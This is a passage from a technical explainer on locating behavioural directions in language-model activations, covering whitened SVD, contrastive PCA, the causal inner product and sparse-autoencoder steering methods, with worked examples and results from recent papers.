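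With many contrasts, whitening can change the writing direction too. For example, when a model plays dozens of roles, each role may differ from the default persona in its own way. The average difference describes only what the roles share, while whitened SVD finds the directions along which they differ most from each other and from the default, relative to ordinary variation. Unlike PCA's directions, its writing directions don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose two features lie 60° apart and vary equally and independently in the reference data. If the contrasts contain them in unequal and uncorrelated amounts, whitened SVD returns exactly those two features as writing directions.

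Having two vectors also allows a more careful ablation. Instead of removing the projection onto a single direction, one can measure with w and subtract along a:

h′ = h − a(wᵀ(h − μ))

In the earlier example of a signal and a heartbeat, both with average zero, the filter recovers the signal. Subtracting the signal along the pattern leaves the heartbeat intact in both channels, which neither of the simpler ablations did. Feucht explains that LEACE, a method for erasing concepts from activations, whitens before projecting for a similar reason, to change the activations as little as possible.

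### The three-axis example with whitening

The paired differences in the PCA example had three coordinates: reply length, the behaviour and a formatting detail. Suppose the reference data are differences between pairs of ordinary replies that don't differ in the behaviour. These differences average zero and have variances of 9, 1 and 0.01 along the three coordinates.

| | Axis 1 (length) | Axis 2 (behaviour) | Axis 3 (formatting) |
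|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasts: average squared value | 9 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Reference: variance | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Ratio with λ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 4.55 | 0.91 |

Length ranked first in PCA, but after whitening it scores only 1, because it varies no more in the contrasts than in ordinary pairs. Formatting now ranks first. Its average shift is only 0.3, compared with 2 for the behaviour, but the reference data vary so little along the formatting axis that the shift is very large relative to that variation. A ridge of 0.1 fixes this by treating every direction as if it had at least that much variance, and the behaviour then ranks first by a wide margin.

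These scores take one axis at a time, whereas the full SVD also includes the cross term between behaviour and formatting. Without a ridge, the first reading direction is proportional to (0, 2, 30), while the writing direction is (0, 2, 0.3), which is again the difference of means. The method recovers the average because the contrasts here exceed the reference only in their average. This is a great improvement on PCA, which would have steered the length of replies, but no improvement on the difference of means.

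The detector is harmed more than the writing direction. On the contrast data, its average projection is 3.6 times its standard deviation, compared with 2 for the behaviour axis alone. This ratio drops to 1.1 on new data in which the formatting no longer accompanies the behaviour. With λ = 0.1, the reading direction becomes roughly (0, 1, 1.26), and its ratio is 2.4 on the original data and 1.98 on the new data. It therefore looks less accurate on the original data but is much more robust. The writing direction barely changes, to about (0, 2, 0.25).

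On the single-axis scores, the behaviour ranks first for any λ between about 0.01 and 9. Above that, λ outweighs the variances in Σ, and length ranks first again. As λ becomes very large, whitened SVD approaches uncentred SVD. The range is wide in this example, but people working with a real model don't know its limits.

### How much reference data is enough?

A ridge is necessary if there are fewer reference activations than dimensions. With n activations, the estimated covariance has at most n − 1 directions of non-zero variance, so computing Σ^(-1/2) would require dividing by zero in the rest. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for adding a ridge in LDA, and notes that the ridge also reduces the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

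*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes the cosine similarity, after whitening, between a direction for correct reasoning and a direction for safe behaviour. Zhu and colleagues estimated each layer's covariance from 600 prompts, in models with 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, and used a ridge of 0.001. In the smaller model, the estimated variance was therefore exactly zero in at least 1,449 dimensions before the ridge was added. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest stayed below 400,000, which they take as evidence that the calculation is numerically stable. It probably is, but a stable calculation can still use inaccurate variances. A direction can receive hundreds of thousands of times the weight of the most variable one because the 600 prompts happened not to vary along it.

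Variance estimates can be inaccurate even when there are more activations than dimensions. Suppose every true variance is 1 and there are four independent activations per dimension, or 8,192 for a model with 2,048 dimensions. The estimated variances will still range from about 0.25 to 2.25, by a standard result on random matrices. Whitening by this estimate favours some directions over others by a factor of up to nine, although their true variances are equal. Neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations, so 8,192 tokens from a few long documents would give a less accurate estimate.

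The ridge mostly affects directions with the smallest estimated variance, where the estimate is least reliable. The right ridge size, λ, depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers, so the same value, such as 0.001, can have different effects. It makes more sense to set λ as a fraction of the average variance and choose the fraction that gives the best detector on held-out questions. For steering, the fraction has to be chosen by testing steering itself, because the worked example shows that λ can greatly change the detector while leaving the writing direction almost unchanged.

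### Choosing the reference data

The reference determines what counts as ordinary variation, and one problem is that it may contain the behaviour itself. Suppose half the reference pairs in the worked example were shifted by +2 along the behaviour axis and the other half by −2. The variance along that axis would rise from 1 to 5, and with λ = 0.1 the behaviour's score would fall from 4.55 to 0.98, just below the score for length. For sycophancy, this could easily happen if the model gives in to the user in many of the reference conversations.

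The reference data may also lack the nuisance variation that whitening is meant to scale down. If all the reference replies were of similar length, so that the variance on axis 1 was 1 instead of 9, length would score 8.2 and rank first. A general sample of web text might have this problem as a reference for dialogue, because it contains little of the apologising and rephrasing that vary between replies.

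A natural compromise is to whiten with the covariance within each class of the contrast data, which excludes the shift between the classes but includes whatever else varies in those conversations. This gives LDA when there are two classes. It is less suitable if the behaviour varies in strength within a class, because whitening then scales down the behaviour's own direction. Taking differences between paired replies removes most of the variation in topic, but raw activations still contain it. Whitening the differences with a covariance computed from raw activations therefore penalises topic directions that already vary little, and needlessly lowers the behaviour's score if part of the behaviour lies along them.

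### Subtracting ordinary variation instead of dividing by it

Abid and colleagues introduced contrastive PCA in 2018 as a way of finding variation that is present in one dataset and absent from another. It takes the leading eigenvectors of

C − rΣ

where r sets how heavily to penalise background variation. In the worked example with r = 1, the three axes score 0, 4 and 0.09, and the first component is the difference of means. The formatting axis causes no trouble here because 0.09 is small in absolute terms. Nor does the method need to invert Σ, so zero variances do no harm.

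Here r replaces λ as the parameter to choose. On the single-axis scores, length scores highest if r is below 0.5 and formatting scores highest if r is above about 4.9. Dividing and subtracting are closely related. As r increases, the largest eigenvalue of C − rΣ falls, and it reaches zero exactly when r equals ρ, the best ratio found by whitened SVD. At that point the eigenvector w satisfies Cw = ρΣw, so it is whitened SVD's reading direction. Contrastive PCA therefore runs from ordinary uncentred PCA at r = 0 to the whitened detector at r = ρ, which is 14 in the example.

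*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to steering. Its method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), takes many concepts and subtracts the average activation over all of them from each concept's own average. For a target concept, it computes the target's scatter around that common average, subtracts r times the mean scatter of the other concepts, and keeps the k leading eigenvectors. It then projects the target's average shift onto those eigenvectors and steers with the result. The projection matters because whitening a single contrast returns the same steering vector, contamination included, whereas projecting onto a few chosen directions discards part of it.

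Xenos and colleagues tested this by skewing the training data towards one topic. For ten concepts from AxBench, they sorted the instructions into five topics and built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one of them. Without the projection, the steering score fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306 on skewed data, where the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. With the projection, the score on skewed data was 0.543 and the cosine similarity was 0.071. Removing the topic direction by hand, using topic labels that CCS doesn't need, gave a score of 0.583. This is good evidence that the method removes one kind of contamination, although a topic that makes up about 90% of the data is unusually easy to find.

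CCS also had the highest score of the seven steering methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on all four benchmarks for each model. The table shows some of the Gemma results. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Big Five personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
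| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

A language model did most of the scoring, but 23 human raters who judged 296 of the AxBench responses ranked the methods in the same order. Some of CCS's advantage comes from tuning, since Xenos and colleagues chose its two settings, k and r, separately for each concept. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, CCS still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method.

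Adding five to ten background concepts also improved the AxBench score markedly compared with a single concept-free background set. The score peaked at 20 concepts and was lower at 50, perhaps because a large pool is more likely to include concepts that resemble the target. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that scatter estimates become unreliable when there are few examples per concept. Their main comparison doesn't include whitening or LDA, so it shows that suppressing background variation helps, but not that subtraction works better than division.

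### The causal inner product

Whitening can also use a covariance that comes from the model's vocabulary instead of from any text. A model's last step multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token and gives each token a score. Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these rows determine how to measure angles between concepts. With Σ now standing for the covariance of the rows, they defined the causal inner product of two vectors as

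⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

which is the ordinary dot product after whitening both vectors by Σ^(-1/2). Under this measure, concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and whether it is male or female, should be perpendicular. Feucht notes that the relevant directions do seem to come out perpendicular in Park and colleagues' experiments, and that LEACE, by contrast, takes its covariance from activations over many inputs.

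If the causal inner product captures something real about concepts, it should help transfer them between languages. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (May 2026) tested this on 17 models and four language pairs. They took directions for 27 word-level concepts, such as male and female or a verb and its past tense. They whitened each direction with the source language's unembedding covariance, rotated it into the target language's space, and reversed the whitening there. They then compared the result with the direction computed in the target language.

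The control was a set of fake covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. These damp and amplify directions by the same amounts as the real matrix, but the directions are random. Real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and fake whitening did so in 51.0%, with no detectable difference between them (p = 0.95). The average gain in cosine similarity was about 0.001 for both. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from spectral regularisation, the general damping of dominant directions, rather than from the particular directions that Σ picks out, though the gains were so small that there was hardly any benefit to explain. The result is evidence against one use of the causal inner product, on word concepts, but is little evidence about whitening by activation covariance to find behaviours.

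The same paper supports the more basic motive for whitening. Concept directions lay mostly where the unembedding matrix varies little. On average, half of a concept vector's squared length lay beyond the top eigenvectors that account for 93% of the variance. For random vectors, the halfway point came at 76% of the variance. The pattern also appeared in linear probes and in the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders. Neither involves subtracting matched words, which could produce the pattern by cancelling whatever the words share. In Gemma and Llama, adding the part of a concept vector that lay in high-variance directions disrupted the model's text more than adding the part in low-variance directions.

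### Does it work on behaviours?

No published experiment appears to have compared how well whitened SVD, PCA and the difference of means steer a model when applied to the same behavioural contrasts. Braun (2025), in a thesis on steering vectors, found that behaviours steer more reliably when the positive and negative activations are better separated along the steering direction. That suggests the ratio of signal to spread is worth measuring, but it doesn't show that choosing directions by this ratio improves them.

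*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Its system steers a model's attention heads towards correct reasoning whenever the next step in a solution seems uncertain. The system uses the LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ computed within the correct and incorrect classes. The experiment, in Qwen3 1.7B, replaced this direction with either the difference of means or a direction from ordinary SVD and left the rest of the system unchanged. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

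| Benchmark | No steering | Difference of means | SVD | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 79.6 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 69.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| AMC23 (maths) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 65.2 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 50.3 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 54.5 |

LDA scored highest on every benchmark, though by small margins. The largest, on AMC23, was two problems out of 40. The result is still surprising, because Wang and colleagues added Σ⁻¹δ to the activations, which is a reading direction. It probably worked because their system also uses the vector to set the steering strength. The system projects the current activation onto the vector and does nothing if the projection is already as high as in typical correct reasoning. With the difference of means, it steered correct reasoning 39% as strongly as incorrect reasoning, and LDA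 reduced this ratio considerably. Switching to LDA changed both the detector and the steering direction, so better detection may account for the entire improvement. Detecting with Σ⁻¹δ and steering with δ would separate the two effects.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a less favourable result for whitening. It studies which instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows when they conflict, and one of the directions it compares is an "IID mass-mean" direction, which usually means the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance. This direction separated the two outcomes better than any other at layer 12. As a steering vector, however, it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, whereas the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, scored 0.530. Probe weights are also directions for reading activations rather than changing them, so that distinction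 can't fully explain the gap in steering scores. Averaging the probes may have cancelled features specific to each type of conflict, which whitening by a single pooled covariance would not do.

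## How does a sparse autoencoder find directions?

PCA and whitened SVD both work from covariances and return at most as many directions as an activation has dimensions. If a model represents more features than that, they can't all have their own component. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return many more directions. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a large set, and each unit has its own direction. Researchers train it once on activations from general text, without specifying a behaviour, and then use contrast data to pick out the units that go with a particular behaviour.

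### Encoder, decoder and loss

The units of an SAE are its latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder, which turns an activation h into latent activations z, and a decoder, which turns those into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)
ĥ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each row of W is the reading direction of one latent. The vector vⱼ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

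‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the latent activations. Training usually keeps every decoder direction vⱼ at length 1. Otherwise, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

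Without the sparsity penalty, the directions would mean very little, because an activation can be a sum of them in infinitely many ways when there are more directions than dimensions. Reconstruction accuracy alone can't determine which sum to use. The penalty favours sums with few active terms. If the model builds activations from a few features at a time, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the sparsest sum may be the one that matches those features.

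### Three features in a plane

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model represents three features, 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Exactly one feature is active at a time, each a third of the time, with strength 1. The average activation is zero and the covariance is

Σ = (v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ)/3 = ½I

The variance is ½ in every direction, so PCA can't single out an axis. Whitening only changes the scale. Even if PCA happened to return v₁, its second component would be perpendicular to v₁ and would match neither of the other features.

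An SAE with three latents can represent this data exactly if its reading directions equal its decoder directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ and its offsets are zero. When the first feature is active with strength 1, the three projections are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns 1 × v₁. The same reasoning applies to the other two features and to any other strength.

The penalty still matters here because the three directions sum to zero, so latent activations of (1 + t, t, t) also rebuild v₁ perfectly for any positive t. The penalty increases with the total activation, 1 + 3t, so it is smallest at t = 0, where only one latent is active.

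The example also shows that the SAE depends on most features being inactive most of the time. If the first two features are active together, the activation is v₁ + v₂ and the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the SAE detects both features but at half their strength. If all three are active, they cancel and the SAE detects nothing. The SAE still depends on inactive features when it is used on real activations, although these have thousands of dimensions, so two features usually overlap far less than in the example.

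In real models, the benefit appears to come partly from sparsity, not only from having more directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave a model sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and replaced some latent activations with those from a sentence containing a different name. They needed fewer and smaller changes to shift the prediction to the new name than when they edited principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The latents were also easier to describe than principal components, though the difference nearly vanished by the final layer.

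### What the different versions change

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks latent activations. Suppose a feature has strength s and only one latent, with activation z, represents it. Training minimises (s − z)² + λz, which gives z = s − λ/2. Every activation is therefore too small by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 gets an activation of zero.

Penalising the number of active latents, known as L0, would avoid this shrinkage. The best choice is then z = s if s is greater than √λ, and zero otherwise, so active latents keep their full strength. However, the count doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. The main alternatives to L1 work around this problem.

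TopK keeps the k largest latent activations for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Every token gets the same number of latents, however complicated it is. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number can differ between tokens.

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and sets values below it to zero, leaving higher values unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with an L0 penalty. Although the loss on any one activation jumps as a threshold changes, the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, so they estimate the slope of that average from activations that fall close to the threshold.

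Suppose the encoder gives three latents the values 2.0, 0.6 and 0.2, where the first two features are present and the third value is interference.

| Version | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| ReLU with its offset lowered by 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

ReLU either lets the interference through or underestimates the real features. TopK would work here with k = 2, but that value would be wrong for a token with more or fewer active features. In practice, TopK and JumpReLU perform similarly. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones at the same sparsity, and that randomly chosen latents from both types were about equally interpretable.

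Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead of the activation rule. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < n and minimise the sum of the errors

‖h − ĥ(m₁)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m₂)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(n)‖²

where ĥ(m) uses only the first m latents. The reason is that sparsity rewards the wrong solution when one feature implies another. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so an SAE can save a latent by having a "comma" latent that also carries the punctuation direction, while the "punctuation" latent stays inactive on commas (a fault known as absorption). A small first group that has to rebuild activations alone can't spend latents on such special cases, so it learns general ones. The cost is a slightly larger reconstruction error. The nested loss works with any of the activation rules, and Bussmann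 and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK for their main experiments.

### Dictionaries that anyone can use

Few researchers train their own SAEs for large models, because several research groups have released trained ones. The two largest recent collections are Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December, and Qwen-Scope, from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The figures below come from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

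| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion |
| Base or chat | Both, for every size | Base, except one chat model of 27 billion |
| Where in the model | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE, every layer | About 16,000 or 256,000 | 32,000 to 128,000, depending on the model |
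| Latents per SAE, largest | About 1 million, at four layers of the residual stream | 128,000 |
| Active latents per token | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Version | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | TopK |

For a behaviour such as sycophancy, the row on base and chat models matters most. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs for Gemma's chat models on conversations that included Gemma's own replies to users. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models, but trains them on educational web text.

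Users also need to know which tokens were left out of an SAE's training. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 leaves out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope drops activations of extreme length, which occur mostly at the first token, but doesn't specify the cut-off. Latent activations at those positions may be meaningless, so it's safest to leave those positions out of the contrast data too.

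### From a dictionary to one behaviour

To find the latents that go with a behaviour, one runs both halves of the contrast data through the encoder and compares averages:

Δⱼ = mean(zⱼ with the behaviour) − mean(zⱼ without it)

Activations have to be encoded before they are averaged, because ReLU makes the encoder non-linear. In the three-feature example, the activations average to zero, and encoding that average would make it seem that no feature is ever present, although each latent is ⅓ on average.

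These differences have a simple relation to the difference of means, d. Write ε = h − ĥ for the reconstruction error of each activation. Averaging h = ĥ + ε over the two groups and subtracting gives

d = Δ₁v₁ + Δ₂v₂ + … + Δₙvₙ + (difference in average ε)

The SAE splits the difference of means, d, into parts that a researcher can inspect one at a time. If a model apologises whenever it gives in, a latent for apologies will rank high alongside any latent for giving in. The researcher can then decide whether to leave out the apology latent, which they couldn't do with the difference of means alone. But an unbalanced dataset will still push irrelevant latents up the ranking, and no latent accounts for the part of d that lies in the error term.

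Ranking by Δⱼ alone favours latents with large activations. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026) multiplies the size of Δⱼ by how often the latent is more active with the target property than without it, and by how consistent the difference is across five subject areas. Only 2–4% of candidate latents pass the resulting filter.

The next step is to label the top candidates by reading the passages that activate them most. When there are many latents, a language model does this, and the usual check is whether it can predict a latent's activations on other text from its own description. Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five results from one layer without selecting them. Predictions from the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" had a correlation of 0.55 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references" and −0.11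 for "actions performed by a subject or object".

A high score can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every case where the latent is active, but it also covers many where the latent is inactive. The best protection is to test a label on passages that fit it but don't come from the latent's top examples. Even an accurate label describes only what activates a latent, and the latent may have little effect on what the model writes.

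### Adding a latent or clamping it

The simplest way to steer with latent j is to use its decoder direction as the steering vector. For example, *Qwen-Scope* examined a reply in which a Qwen3 model had slipped from English into Chinese, ranked the latents by their activation on it, and found that a latent for Chinese text was strongly active. Subtracting that latent's direction kept the reply in English.

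The alternative is to clamp the latent to a chosen value. One could change zⱼ and pass the decoder's output on to the next layer, but this would also discard the reconstruction error, which can be damaging. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by changing only the part that belongs to the latent. To clamp latent j at a value q,

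h′ = h + (q − zⱼ)vⱼ

Everything else in the activation, including the error, stays as it was.

Adding a direction moves every activation by the same amount, whereas clamping moves each one only as far as is needed to bring the latent to its set value. Clamping a latent to zero therefore changes nothing on tokens where it is already inactive, but ablating a direction can still change the activation there. In the three-feature example, suppose only the second feature is active and we ablate v₁. The activation v₂ has a projection of −½ on v₁, so ablation adds ½v₁, and the reading for the second feature falls from 1 to 0.75. Clamping the first latent to zero would not change the activation.

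Clamping a latent to q doesn't guarantee that the encoder will return q for it afterwards, though. If we clamp the first latent to 1 in the same situation, the activation becomes v₁ + v₂ and the encoder returns ½ for both features, so the first rises by half the intended amount and the second is halved. Overlap is much smaller in a real model, but a large q can still slightly change many latents.

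### Behaviours spread over several latents

Often no single latent matches the behaviour. Harel-Canada and Sahai looked for grammatical constructions, such as the passive voice, in two Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, a handful of latents represented many constructions, and a single one was often enough. In the 9-billion-parameter model, with SAEs of 16,000 latents, each construction was spread over 5 to 15 individually weak latents.

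They solve this by applying SVD to differences between latent activations. They collected 46,579 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, covering 104 linguistic phenomena. For each phenomenon, they built a matrix in which each row is the difference in latent activations for one pair, and took the leading right singular vectors. They then set the negative entries to zero and used the remaining ones as weights on the decoder directions. Their reason for dropping the negative entries is that latents can't have negative activations. But subtracting a decoder direction can still reduce the activation of an active latent, so this step discards some usable information.

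The purpose was to watermark text by making a model favour certain constructions that a detector can later recognise. With ten directions per phenomenon, the detector identified all 100 watermarked texts from each model, at a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. The watermark lowered the text's quality, as scored by another model, by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger, compared with 7.5 to 11.5 for three established watermarks that alter word frequencies. The detector reads the finished text without any steering, so the steering must have changed the writing itself. It also seems to have changed the grammar, as intended, because swapping or deleting words left detection at 100%, while a paraphrasing tool that restructures sentences cut it to 12% and 10%. The study compares the method with other watermarks, so it doesn't show that SVD finds better directions than a plain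 average would. When Harel-Canada and Sahai used the same SAEs, trained on base models, to steer the chat versions, the loss of quality rose to 4.1 points for both.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, keep the difference of means but emphasise some of its parts. Their method, SDCV, scores each latent by

|Δⱼ| / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

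It multiplies the activations of the k best latents by a factor m, decodes, adds the reconstruction error back, and computes a steering vector from the altered activations. For the difference of means, the algebra above shows what this does:

d′ = d + (m − 1)(the sum of Δⱼvⱼ over the k chosen latents)

With m between 10 and 100, the chosen latents dominate. Doubling a latent's activations would double the numerator of its score and quadruple the denominator, halving the score, so the method favours latents with small activations.

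Zhao and colleagues tested the method in Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts per behaviour. The table shows how much steering increased the percentage of replies with the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | With SDCV | Linear probe | With SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
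| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

SDCV did better in all twelve comparisons, but many of the gains are tiny in absolute terms, since two points is one prompt out of 50. SDCV also has two extra settings to tune. Zhao and colleagues tried using between 50 and 50,000 of the 131,072 latents. At the upper end, the method no longer isolates a few interpretable parts of the behaviour. Still, amplifying latents outside the chosen set usually made steering worse, which is some evidence that the score separates useful latents from noise.

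Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looks at how often each latent is active and ignores how strongly. If latent j is active on a fraction p of one dataset and q of the other, its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is the average information that the latent's being active or not gives about which dataset a token came from. With base-2 logarithms, a latent active on 90% of one dataset and 10% of the other scores 0.53 bits. One active on 2% and 0% scores 0.010, slightly more than one active on 55% and 45%, at 0.007.

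Morise selects latents one at a time instead of simply taking those with the highest scores. It estimates how adding a vector would change the firing rates of all the latents, based on how the decoder directions overlap with the encoder's reading directions. At each step, it adds the latent that brings the predicted rates closest to those of the target dataset, skipping any that would move them too far from those of general text. Two latents with nearly the same effect are therefore unlikely to both be selected.

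The main test used steering to control which of seven kinds of question a model wrote about a topic, such as a question about causes or evidence. In Gemma 2 9B, Morise's method produced the intended kind 94.6% of the time on average at layer 31, compared with 88.4% for SDCV and 82.0% for an instruction in the prompt. At layer 20, the two steering methods were almost level, at 86.5% and 85.8%. Questions about scope account for three quarters of the gap between them at layer 31, with Morise's method at 92.5% and SDCV at 59.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, SDCV did better only on questions about scope.

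The selected latents don't always look relevant. In a second experiment, which contrasted harmful and harmless replies, four of the ten most influential latents responded to obviously related text. The other six responded mostly to conversational phrases, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone choosing latents by their labels would probably have left these out.

### Whitening the inputs

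Unlike PCA, an SAE can still find directions in data whitened by their own covariance, because it relies on sparsity rather than variance. The data in the three-feature example are already white apart from their scale. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* tests whether whitening helps by whitening the activations, applying the encoder, penalty and decoder in whitened coordinates, and reversing the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error.

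The experiments used two small models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The first row is the accuracy of classifying text with a single latent. The second row measures how well ablating 20 latents removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. The third measures whether ablating the latents for one category leaves the other categories intact.

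| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting one category only | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved accuracy with one latent for both the ReLU and TopK versions, but lost about 5% of the variance rebuilt. It produced large gains on the two ablation tests only for ReLU, which started from very low scores and, even with whitening, still did worse than TopK without it. For TopK, the changes on those tests were too small to distinguish from chance. The recent open collections use TopK or JumpReLU, so whitening may only improve detection for them.

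Whitening can also prevent dead latents, which never activate and so receive no gradient to improve them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die in training. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of the problem to the average activation, μ. For a latent with reading direction w, the value before ReLU is

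w·h = w·μ + w·(h − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If μ is large and w points away from it, the sum is never positive, and the latent is dead before training begins. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the overall spread of the activations around it. Simon and colleagues calculate that, with 100,000 activations and random starting weights, the share of latents dead for this reason is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is practically zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5, and approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK makes the problem worse because it selects the same few latents, those best aligned with μ, on every token.

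Subtracting the average eliminates most of these dead latents without whitening. In the protein model ESM3, it reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero. Whitening deals with the remaining cases, mainly in protein and genomic models, where a few directions hold so much of the variance that most latents never rank among the top k. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tested, so for finding behavioural directions, preventing dead latents is a weaker reason to whiten than the gain in detection.

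## Which behaviours have been located with these methods?

The best results so far concern character, meaning whether a model behaves as its usual helpful self, as a villain or as a flatterer. Researchers have used PCA to find the main direction along which a model's roles differ, and a sparse autoencoder to find latents that make a model malicious. Character may suit these methods because a role affects every sentence of a reply. Averaging activations over many whole replies therefore preserves the role while cancelling out much of the wording and subject matter.

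### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a chat model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, but it can play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study how activations differ between characters. They gave three open models 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five versions of the instructions for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every version, giving 1,200 answers per role. A separate model judged whether each answer adopted the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI), or not at all.

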